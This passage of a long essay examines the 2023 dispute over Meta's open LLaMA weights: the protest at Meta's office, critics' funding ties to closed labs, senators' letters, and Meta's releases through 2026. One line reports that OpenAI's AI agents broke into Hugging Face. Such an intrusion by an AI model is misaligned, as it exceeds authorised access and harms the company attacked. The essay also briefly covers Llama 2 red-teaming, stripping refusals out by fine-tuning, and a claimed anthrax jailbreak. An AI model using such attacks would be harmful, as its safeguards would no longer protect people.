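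But nobody in the discussion estimated how much income the closed labs had lost to Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4. Open models may also speed up the labs' work. The reader who listed the lost income as a benefit also listed drawbacks, including that researchers could use open models for experiments in making AI more capable, and that volunteers might find faster ways to train and run models. The closed labs could use these discoveries. A cheap competitor might also push the labs to release stronger models sooner to keep their customers.

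One reply to this list was that its points were good, but that it mattered more that Meta would keep sharing weights as its models became more powerful. This addresses the claim that Llama 2 itself was harmless, but not the point about income, which would become stronger if Meta caught up with its rivals and gave away a model as good as theirs.

Another LessWrong reader feared that the protest might make Meta look good, because giving people something for free looks generous. If the protest did persuade people, the reader thought it would improve the reputation of the closed labs, which had more advanced models, by making them look responsible in comparison. The reader thought a protest against OpenAI for developing its models would be more likely to succeed.

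Elmore replied that the public was much less divided about AI than LessWrong users were, and cited a poll showing wide support for slowing and regulating it. She thought most people did not understand the danger of sharing weights, so media attention would help. But support for regulating AI in general does not show what the public thought about sharing weights, and Elmore's remark implies that most people had not formed an opinion on it.

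In the same reply, Elmore wrote that "other AI companies think sharing weights is really irresponsible". Her criticism of Meta in the press notice had similarly begun with "Unlike other top AI labs". In both statements she treats the closed labs' practice as the responsible norm, and on LessWrong she also uses the companies' opinion to support her own, although they had a commercial interest in holding it. A critic who suspects regulatory capture could quote these lines as evidence that the closed labs' view had shaped the protest.

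The quotations are weak evidence that Elmore was acting for the labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did keep the weights of their best models private, and a protest against Meta's policy could hardly have avoided the comparison. She made the remarks in public, to readers who included strong critics of those companies, and PauseAI and others had already protested at closed labs that year, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The quotations fit the alliance claim better, since a closed lab could have repeated her contrast in its own lobbying whether or not she wanted it to.

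Linch, a forum user who worked in grantmaking and planned to attend, thought that some of his funding probably came indirectly from Meta, and he wanted to counteract any bias this might cause. He was "pretty uncertain" whether the protest would do more good than harm, but thought that most healthy movements included some public protest.

### The complaint that the organisers dropped

In the first version of the announcement, Elmore also demanded that Meta stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community", because the Open Source Initiative did not consider Llama models open source.

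Ngo thought this contradicted the rest of the protest, because the organisers were accusing Meta of being both too open and not open enough. He worried that journalists would build their headlines around the second accusation. Even Johnston, who had defended the rest of Elmore's wording, thought this complaint pointed in the wrong direction.

Elmore said that people trusted the phrase "open source" because of the history of open-source software, but that publishing a model's weights was different. She also thought the licence was arguably anti-competitive, which made her doubt Meta's claim that it only wanted to share its tools. Ngo replied that what she wanted from Meta was even further from open source, and that it was reasonable for Meta to claim some of the benefits of openness for a partly open release.

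Ben West, another participant, tried to defend the complaint with a hypothetical in which Meta falsely claimed its models were curing cancer. He argued that people could object to the claim even if their own preferred policy would do less to cure cancer. Steven Byrnes replied that if Meta then really set out to cure cancer, onlookers would think the protesters had won, and would be baffled if the protesters came back the next week to say that Meta had made things worse. West found this persuasive.

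Both had a point. Protesters could consistently want Meta to describe its models accurately and to keep the weights private. But on a protest sign, the complaint became a demand that Meta could meet by making Llama fully open source, the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Elmore removed the demand because it was too confusing.

The underlying criticism did not depend on wanting closed models. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues that companies benefit from assuming that the virtues of open-source software also apply to AI. She accepts that open models are useful, for example to a business that needs to keep its data away from a cloud provider, but disputes that they automatically spread power more widely or make AI easier to scrutinise.

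Elmore called the Meta event "kind of an experiment." She wrote, apparently while still preparing it, that the irreversible proliferation of model weights was harder to explain than she had expected. Even knowledgeable people needed a lot of background to understand it. A general pause in AI development was simpler to explain, and people could support it for different reasons, so she planned to focus on a pause at her next several events.

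A pause would also have applied to the companies building the most advanced models, which Prometheus considered more dangerous than Meta. Elmore did not give this as her reason for the change, but the change would have made it harder to describe her campaign as a service to the closed labs.

### How Meta and defenders of open models replied

Meta stated its position most clearly in its wider defence of open release. In July 2023, Meta (2023) published a statement of support for its "open approach to today's AI", signed by academics, investors and technology executives. One signatory was Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of Inflection, which was building closed models. Because the statement referred to "today's AI", it was compatible with much of what the critics believed, since Ngo and Barnett also thought the existing models were acceptable.

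Two months after the protest, Meta said there had been no downside to sharing its AI technology, according to Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology* (2023). Meta could easily see the benefits of developers around the world helping to improve its models, but harm to other people was much harder to see because Meta could not observe what people did with their copies. Even if the claim was true, it covered less than a year of releases and did not answer the protesters' concern about stronger models.

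Meta (2024) conceded more to its critics in a March 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying open weights. Meta accepted that releasing AI involved a "risk/reward tradeoff" and described itself as "not dogmatic" about openness. It also argued that the United States would benefit if developers around the world built on American technology.

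Meta pointed out that it had published safeguards such as Llama Guard, a model that developers can use to filter requests and answers. Like the cloud filters Zuckerberg had described to senators, Llama Guard helps honest businesses but does not restrain a criminal who runs Llama himself.

Zuckerberg also continued to argue that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, including in an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in August 2026. The argument is serious, but it also suits Meta as a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic.

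Commercial interests shaped the public debate on both sides. In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes an "open science" approach to AI. Fortune (2023) reported that technology leaders on both the open and closed sides were calling for regulation while lobbying for rules that would favour them. Anyone who distrusts a closed lab's warnings about open weights because of its commercial interest has the same reason to distrust Meta's reassurances.

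People outside Meta emphasised trust. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla told Tech Brew (*The divide over open-source AI, explained*, 2024) that regulators, researchers and activists could not tell whether closed systems were biased or behaving properly without looking inside them. This is a drawback of closed models that the protesters' demands did not address. The structured access that Seger and colleagues had proposed would reduce the problem, though researchers would depend on the company's permission.

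Daniel Jeffries, who writes in favour of open-source AI, was much more hostile. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he claimed that "big companies and activists" wanted to make open-source AI illegal and force everyone to use models that companies controlled. He was right that some activists wanted to stop companies from publishing powerful models, and Elmore's demand would have stopped Meta from doing so. But he treated companies that would gain customers from a ban and protesters who wanted AI companies in general to slow down as one group.

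## How independent of the closed labs were these critics?

The people who criticised Meta's open-weight releases in 2023 had very different relationships with the closed labs. The Future of Life Institute was funded mainly by a gift from the co-founder of a cryptocurrency, but one of its directors had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, had given OpenAI $30 million and had family ties to Anthropic's founders. It also paid the salary of a former OpenAI employee in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. But most of these critics also made demands of the closed labs, some of them harsher than anything they asked of Meta.

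A funder can influence a critic without giving instructions. It can choose people who already agree with it, and people who hope for another grant may avoid criticising the funder's friends. A grant from someone with ties to OpenAI is therefore a good reason to look closely at what a critic did. But it does not establish the agency claim, that the critic acted for OpenAI, without some sign that the tie affected what the critic asked for.

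### Open Philanthropy, Facebook and the closed labs

Most of Open Philanthropy's money, about $7 billion in all, has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna (Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The couple started its parent foundation in 2011, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

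In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory that mostly did technical research. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the research the grant would fund. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work with one other board member, and visit about once a week.

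Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. By the time of the dispute over LLaMA, Open Philanthropy no longer had a formal role at OpenAI, but Karnofsky still had a family connection to Anthropic, where Daniela Amodei is president. Anthropic had hired him by February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

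Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic himself. Longterm Wiki, a reference site of uneven reliability, estimates that he put $20 million to $50 million into the company's first two funding rounds. That was a tiny part of his fortune, which was around $10 billion by Transformer's figures, although the stake later became worth far more. Sam Bankman-Fried also paid for efforts to reduce the danger from AI while his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in 2022, before the LLaMA leak.

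When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant, it also described an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about openness. At its launch in 2015, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI broadly as a way to make the technology safe. Open Philanthropy thought this might work, but said "the opposite may also turn out to be true" if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It added that OpenAI's more recent publications were consistent with this concern, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between the two organisations.

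This history matters for the claim that the closed labs invented or inflated the danger to hold back open rivals. A charity published doubts about open distribution six years before LLaMA, when OpenAI had no chatbot to sell, and it held to them despite OpenAI's early optimism about openness. But the history also means that a researcher who worried about open weights shared the outlook of a very large source of grants.

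Moskovitz made money from Facebook, and if he still held Meta shares in 2023, a restriction on Meta could have cost him money. But his stake in Anthropic gave him an interest in seeing Meta restricted. Linch, a grantmaker who planned to attend the protest outside Meta's office, thought that he and most people in effective altruism probably received some money indirectly from Meta. He gave this as a reason to go, because he wanted to counteract the bias.

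Linch also expected to lose relatively little from the protest, because he thought he was less likely than most of his peers to get a job at an AI company. His reasoning points to a kind of dependence that does not appear in grant records. Many people who worried about AI might later want to work for the closed labs, so they had a reason not to make enemies there, whoever was paying them at the time.

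### The Future of Life Institute's donors

The Future of Life Institute had asked for licences that could restrict access to the weights of highly capable models. According to its *Finances*, Elon Musk funded its first research grant programme shortly after its founding in 2014, and it has since received more than 1,800 donations. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and their funders, values the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. The institute keeps part of the money as an endowment.

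The institute took in $624,714 in 2023, $600,000 of it from one person, and Buterin's gift covered the shortfall. It therefore had little need to please new donors while it campaigned that year for a pause and for licensing. In earlier years it had also received about $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, much less than Buterin gave.

Buterin does not appear to control what the institute asks for. The institute says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and he has publicly distanced himself from its politics. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he said that large political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. He also said he became involved with the institute after the creators of Shiba Inu, a novelty cryptocurrency, sent him half of its supply.

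The institute's main link to the closed labs is Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who co-founded it, has been on its board ever since, and has given it money. Fortune (2020) described him as an early backer of OpenAI, and in 2021 he led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest, because a person with money in a closed lab helped govern a group that wanted regulators to decide who could publish powerful models. The institute replies that he is one of five directors and that the same conflict-of-interest policy applies to all of them.

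The institute now refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. The rule would still let someone who owns shares in such a company give their own money, and it does not by itself show what the policy was in 2023.

The institute's requests are better evidence of its independence than its rules on donations. The six-month pause it called for in March 2023 would have stopped Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, from building a model that could overtake OpenAI's. OpenAI had less to lose, since it could have kept selling GPT-4 while nobody built anything better. If Tallinn's investment had determined the institute's policy, one would expect a proposal less harmful to Anthropic.

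### The smaller nonprofits and the protest's organiser

The Center for AI Policy wanted to require licences for models only slightly better than Llama 2. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote in the spring of 2025 that it had launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had any political experience. It made its first few professional hires the following winter, after it had proposed its licensing threshold and endorsed the senators' framework. Much of the original team then left.

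By the time Green-Lowe wrote, the organisation had grown to ten staff and was within 30 days of closing. He said "traditional donors" would not pay to keep it going. A closed lab that wanted a front group in Washington could have kept this one open for a very small part of its budget, so it is unlikely that any closed lab was using it that way in 2025. This does not show who paid the staff who joined after the volunteers.

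Green-Lowe was pleased that journalists had moved on from what he called "an unhealthy interest in our movement's funding sources" to discussing policy. But that interest seems reasonable, since an organisation that asks Congress to license AI companies should expect people to ask whether any of those companies funds it. Disclosing its funding sources would answer that question better than good relations with reporters.

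Tallinn has also funded work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers led the main paper arguing against publishing some future models. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists $756,000 from him in 2025, including $696,000 in matching money. The grant is relevant to the centre's independence today, but Seger, Dreksler and colleagues published their paper two years earlier, so the grant does not show who funded it.

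Holly Elmore did not name a funder in her announcement of the protest outside Meta's office. The protest cost little, so who paid her salary matters more. Her later relations with the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, are clearer. By March 2026 she was executive director of PauseAI US, and Transformer reported that she had publicly accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

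Elmore may be wrong about the motive, since a funder could simply think that protests don't work. But she was publicly at odds with Open Philanthropy, the funder with the closest ties to Anthropic. She thought it served the closed labs by refusing to fund people who wanted to stop their work. The usual accusation, from its critics in Washington, was that it served the labs by paying people to promote concern about AI risk. Both accusations could be partly right if Open Philanthropy preferred rules the labs could accept, but Elmore would still have been outside that arrangement.

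Money from Anthropic's founders and employees may soon matter much more than it did in 2023. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer calculated that this would come to about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever distributed. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Some nonprofits already refuse such money, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and takes none from AI companies or their executives. The founders' shares were worth far less in 2023, when the critics of LLaMA made their requests, so the pledges are a poor guide to how independent those critics were.

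### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation for majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress.

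The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the programme at the centre of the dispute. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years in government or at think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start. Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable money, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

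The same filings list $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organisations pass on other donors' money, so their names do not show who chose to support Horizon.

Many of the people Politico interviewed called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The article also described critics who feared that the fellows' network would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules "that would tie the hands of tech firms". These critics thought AI companies would benefit because Congress would neglect rules about present harms. Meta's defenders made a different charge about open weights, that new rules on models would benefit the closed labs. A single funder could cause either problem, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

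The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro notes that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. Horizon also reasonably argued that legislators had been slow to understand social media and the gig economy and would struggle with AI as well. Few people understand advanced AI without having worked at a company that builds it or studied alongside those who do. But Congress could have paid for experts itself. When one donor pays for so many of them, people who share that donor's view of AI get an advantage.

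Meta had its own ways of reaching officials. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. But lobbyists must register and speak openly for their clients, while a fellow advises a senator from inside the office as a member of staff.

In June, William Falcon of Lightning AI said it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. The first solid support for that impression is that a former OpenAI employee worked as a fellow in Blumenthal's office. But Lazzaro does not report when the fellow joined the office, or whether the fellow had any part in the letter to Meta, which Blumenthal and Hawley sent four months before the article appeared.

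The letter's contents are mixed evidence of the senators' independence. A former OpenAI employee could easily have suggested the company's system card as the standard for disclosure, but would have had less reason to suggest complaining that GPT-4 was hard to study. The senators also focused on fraud and personal data rather than the long-term risks that Politico associated with the fellows.

### Did activists press the closed labs as well?

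PauseAI and others had protested at closed labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, before the Meta protest, and they continued afterwards. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported that about a dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 13 May 2024. OpenAI was announcing a more advanced version of its main model that day, and governments were due to meet in Seoul the following week to discuss AI safety.

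The protesters wanted companies to stop developing general systems more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not object to more routine AI products. Liron Shapira, a spokesperson for PauseAI, said that existing models were only a few steps away from exceeding human intelligence, and that nobody knew how to control such a system. The group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, called for an international treaty. One sign asked OpenAI's engineers to quit.

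This was a much bigger demand than Elmore had made of Meta. Meta could have kept the weights of its next model private and still trained, sold and profited from its AI, whereas OpenAI could not have agreed to PauseAI's demand without giving up its main business plan. It is very hard to see why a closed lab would pay people to persuade its own engineers to leave, even if someone might suspect it of arranging a little criticism of itself for appearances.

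The protest also weakens the forum user Prometheus's complaint that people in effective altruism attacked Meta because the other companies had recruited from their movement. Some of those people were protesting against the other companies too. The complaint is stronger as a description of where the money went. If Elmore was right that Coefficient Giving would not pay for PauseAI US, the activists who opposed every lab may have struggled to find funding while people with gentler proposals did better.

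The Center for AI Policy proposed similarly broad laws. It published model legislation in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The later version would have required private auditors to examine the most advanced models from every American developer, and a government office could have blocked a release if it found the audit inadequate. It would also have let groups of people sue over an AI disaster that caused them at least $1 billion in damage. All of this would have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, though he did not ask for one.

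### The senators' record with other AI companies

Hawley began his questions at the July 2023 hearing by asking Dario Amodei who owned Anthropic. According to Hendrix, Amodei said that Google was an investor but that he could not remember the exact size of its stake. Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 per cent of the company, and Amodei said this sounded broadly correct. When Hawley asked why the deal had not been public at the time, Amodei said he could not speak for Google. He added that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing.

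Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present and that he could not speak about the future. Hawley worried that a company able to combine a language model with search could hold people's attention for longer, sell them more products and aim misinformation at particular voters. When Amodei described Anthropic's efforts to train its model to follow ethical principles, Hawley asked whether the company also told it "not to help massive companies make a profit".

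He was just as suspicious of OpenAI, and noted that Microsoft's reported stake in it was close to 49 per cent. In his opening statement he had said that the companies in AI were the same ones Congress had failed to control in social media, naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. These remarks suggest that he was not trying to protect the closed labs from an open competitor.

Blumenthal was friendlier than Hawley. He introduced Anthropic as a company founded to build AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and thanked it and OpenAI for the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House the week before. But he also called those commitments unspecific and unenforceable, and wanted a new regulator with real power over the companies that had made them. Blumenthal's office employed a former OpenAI worker and Hawley's did not, which might explain the difference in tone. It could equally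 reflect the two senators' temperaments, or the courtesy a chairman shows to his witnesses.

The two senators had introduced a bill together a few weeks before the hearing. It would have stopped AI companies from relying on Section 230, the American law that protects internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley said the aim was to let Americans sue any company that develops or deploys AI. The bill could have exposed the closed labs more than Meta, because a hosted chatbot runs on the company's own computers. Meta is further removed from the output of a downloaded copy of LLaMA, so a court might be slower to blame it.

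On 12 September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a broader framework, with a new federal agency, licences for AI companies, privacy rules and penalties for violating civil rights. The next day Hawley criticised Schumer's private forum with technology executives, who included both Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He had earlier called the forum a gathering of monopolists, and now said he disliked "the whole framework" of expecting the companies to share their wisdom with senators, according to Confino.

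The framework took a long time to become a bill. Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that the senators had released a single page and never published legislation to fill in the details. That September the senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a federal evaluation programme. Such a law would first affect the companies with the strongest models, whether or not they publish the weights.

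Hawley has continued to pursue the closed labs. In September 2026 he opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, Axios reported in "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach". This is evidence of a consistent attitude, but an inquiry three years later provides little evidence about who influenced the letter of June 2023.

The senators also had reasons to distrust Meta that were unrelated to open weights. Hawley had attacked the largest technology companies in his book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, and the letter about LLaMA ended by asking whether Meta had trained its models on its users' data. In November 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal joined four other senators in demanding documents from Zuckerberg about harm to children on Meta's platforms. Massachusetts had alleged in a lawsuit that Meta's executives knew about such harm and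 misled the public, and former Facebook executive Arturo Béjar had just testified that he had warned Zuckerberg about it. *Bipartisan Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg After Newly Unsealed Court Filing* (2023), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, sets out the accusations.

This older quarrel explains the senators' interest in LLaMA more simply than secret pressure from OpenAI does. It also means they were not neutral judges of Meta. After a similar leak, a company with a better reputation in their committee might have received a private phone call instead of a public letter accusing it of carelessness.

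### How much did the ties matter?

The best case that the critics were compromised is that a small group of people shared money, homes, jobs and ideas, not that anyone was secretly paid. Karnofsky's organisation funded OpenAI, advised it from its board and paid for staff in the offices that were writing AI law, while his wife's company sold a closed model. Tallinn put money into both the labs and their critics. People who worried about open weights were more likely to find grants, fellowships and colleagues in this circle, so nobody needed to tell a researcher there to worry.

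Senators could then hear the same warning from a company's chief executive, a nonprofit and a member of their own staff, and take it for three independent opinions. If all three had learned it from the same people, it deserved less weight. This is a serious problem even if all three were honest and the warning was correct. In Transformer, Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, raised a related concern about Anthropic's employees, pointing out that companies run obvious risks by paying people to hold them accountable.

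However, the most reliable signs of independence are requests that the labs would have badly wanted to avoid. The Future of Life Institute asked them to halt training, PauseAI asked their engineers to resign, and Hawley wanted to make it easier to sue them. Shared ideas also don't explain why Hawley signed the letter, since he was outside this circle and distrusted nearly everyone in the industry.

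The argument from shared ideas fits some critics much better than others. It fits the Centre for the Governance of AI reasonably well, because Tallinn's money has gone to it and its proposals would have let the labs keep working. It fits the Future of Life Institute less well, because the institute had its own endowment and the labs had little reason to welcome its main demand. It mostly fails for Elmore because of her quarrel with Coefficient Giving. Her group was also the only one of these critics to ask Meta directly to stop publishing weights altogether.

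The senators' independence is the hardest to judge. Blumenthal's fellow is the closest documented link between a closed lab and anyone who pressured Meta, and such a link would be worth investigating in any other industry. But the letter also needed Hawley's signature, and seven weeks after signing it he asked Anthropic's chief executive how much of the company Google owned.

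## Did the pressure change Meta's releases or the law?

The 2023 pressure did not stop Meta from publishing weights. Six weeks after Senators Blumenthal and Hawley questioned the first LLaMA release, Meta offered Llama 2 to almost anyone. Meta did not launch a closed flagship model until April 2026, and by then it had business reasons to do so. Congress never enacted the licensing system that the two senators proposed, and no federal rule appears to have barred an American company from publishing a model's weights. The critics may have had more influence on what Meta tests and discloses, but competitors and foreign governments were pushing the company in the same direction.

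### Wider access to Llama 2

Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023 (Meta, 2023). People still had to give Meta their contact details and accept a licence, but they no longer had to be researchers. The first LLaMA had drawn more than 100,000 requests for access, according to Adgully's *Meta, Microsoft unveil next-gen open source large language model Llama*. The senators had asked how Meta chose among the applicants, which the number of requests does not show.

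The new licence mainly restricted competitors, through two clauses that did not make the model safer. The first required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Robison (2023) pointed out in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that Snapchat and probably TikTok would have had to seek it. The licence applied this test only at the date of release, so a small company that later grew past the limit would not need permission. The second clause forbade customers to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

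Meta also published a policy that prohibited criminal and military uses. Like the first LLaMA licence, it could not stop someone who already had a copy from violating it.

### Safety testing and documentation

The senators had complained that Meta published no meaningful risk assessment of LLaMA and described few steps to prevent abuse. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the new model, addressed much of this complaint in a long section on safety. Most of that section is about Llama 2-Chat, the version Meta had tuned for conversation.

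Meta's researchers tuned the chat model to refuse dangerous requests in three ways. First, they trained it on safe answers that people had written. Second, they had people write risky prompts and choose the safest of several answers, then used those choices to train another model that scored the chat model's answers during further training. Third, they put a reminder to be safe and responsible in front of a risky prompt, recorded the improved answer, and trained the chat model to answer that way without the reminder.

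More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to make the models misbehave. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by how many prompts that produced a forbidden answer each tester found per hour. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, which is still about one every two hours. On a standard test, the share of toxic answers from the largest model fell from 24.6 per cent before tuning to 0.01 per cent afterwards.

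The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The researchers called the findings "marginal" and said they had dealt with them, but did not describe the questions or the answers. The paper therefore does not show whether Tristan Harris was right when he claimed, two months later, that his engineers had got Llama 2 to give instructions for making anthrax.

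These improvements protected people who used the chat model as Meta supplied it. Meta also published the base model, which had no safety tuning, and the largest base model did slightly worse on the toxicity test than its predecessor (24.6 per cent against 21.8). The researchers chose not to filter toxic text out of the training data, partly because a model that has seen hate speech is better at detecting it. They warned developers to add safety training to the base model before using it, but a criminal would have no reason to do so. They did not report testing the chat model after it had been fine-tuned to stop refusing.

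The Llama 2 paper also casts doubt on the choice of training data as a safeguard, which Mark Zuckerberg listed among Meta's precautions when he spoke to senators that September. According to the paper, Meta left out its own users' data and certain sites that held a lot of personal information, both for privacy reasons, and did no further filtering.

Meta became less open about the sources of its training data. The LLaMA paper had listed them, but the Llama 2 paper described them only as a new mix of publicly available material. Meta's exclusion of user data from Llama 2's training did answer one of the senators' questions, though they had asked it about the earlier model.

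The senators had also asked when Meta thought full access to a model was necessary. The paper's section on release strategy argues that openness spreads expertise and lowers costs for small businesses, but it sets no condition under which Meta would keep a model private. The researchers did hold back the 34-billion-weight version of Llama 2 because they had not had time to test it enough. Safety work therefore delayed a release, although a larger and stronger version was already public.

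### Did the letter cause these changes?

The senators' letter of 6 June probably did not cause Meta's safety work on Llama 2. Meta trained the models between January and July 2023, and testers ran several rounds of attacks on them over months, so much of this work must already have been under way when the senators wrote. VentureBeat also reported within about a week of the letter that Meta planned a commercial version, which left very little time to reverse a policy of giving access only to researchers.

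Meta had a commercial reason to tune the model anyway. Touvron and colleagues wrote that earlier open models were not suitable substitutes for ChatGPT, Bard or Claude, which their developers had heavily tuned to be useful and safe. Businesses do not want chatbots that insult their customers. The researchers explained their attack testing by saying it "has been done for other LLMs", and did not mention the senators.

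One example in the paper does resemble a complaint in the senators' letter, that LLaMA would write a message in which a son begs his parent for money. The paper shows an early version of Llama 2-Chat writing a scam email that asks for $10,000, and the final version refusing. Meta may have chosen the example with its critics in mind, but scam emails are such a common test that the resemblance is weak evidence of that.

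The letter is more likely to have influenced the documentation than the model. Meta was still tuning the models in July, and its researchers could have expanded their account of the safety work after the senators compared the company unfavourably with OpenAI. Blumenthal noticed the improvement at the hearing that month. Internal messages or an early draft of the paper could show whether his letter contributed to it. Meta did the opposite of what the senators seemed to want on access, their main concern.

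### Meta's policy after Llama 2

Meta kept publishing its main models through Llama 4 in April 2025. Its licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, still included the 700-million-user clause.

Meta gave both public-spirited and commercial reasons for this policy. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reports that when Meta released Llama 2, it said outsiders could test open models and help fix their faults. A Forrester analyst told Robison that Meta wanted to become "the default provider" and make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price.

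Zuckerberg laid out much of the business case himself in an open letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that giving models away did not cost Meta much because it did not earn its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's rules for phones, and he repeated his argument that openness makes models safer.

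Releasing the weights openly seemed to work for Meta. Hays (2024), in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*, credited Llama's availability with helping the company catch up with OpenAI and Google. By then there were reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a model for military purposes, the kind of misuse the critics had expected. Asked about safety by Hays's colleague that December, a Meta vice president talked about the benefits of openness instead.

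The first clear sign of a more cautious policy came in July 2025. Zuckerberg wrote that "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety problems and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. This was consistent with what he had told senators in 2023.

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) described this as a departure from Llama, which had fallen behind the rest of the industry.

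Meta returned to open weights within months. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a personal computer with one graphics card. On 12 October it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said could rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of the model it had kept closed in April.

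In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion at a time, so it can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. Meta tested it against a written framework for severe risks and concluded that it met the thresholds for release.

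Meta still set the thresholds and judged the results itself. It published what it called detailed results in the model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders would therefore get the full report only after the weights were public, too late to use it to stop the release.

### Outside pressure or business?

Meta's release policy has followed its commercial position more closely than it has followed the criticism. Meta gave away models when it was behind OpenAI and Google and sold no access to its own. It kept its leading model private after Llama fell behind and Meta had spent heavily on a new superintelligence team. Meta now also offers developers its own API, which gives it a reason to keep its best models private that it did not have in 2024.

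Meta's return to open weights also had a commercial side. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Chinese companies led the market for open models, and businesses were growing wary of large AI bills. Zuckerberg used the release of Muse Glimmer to call for lower American barriers to open models.

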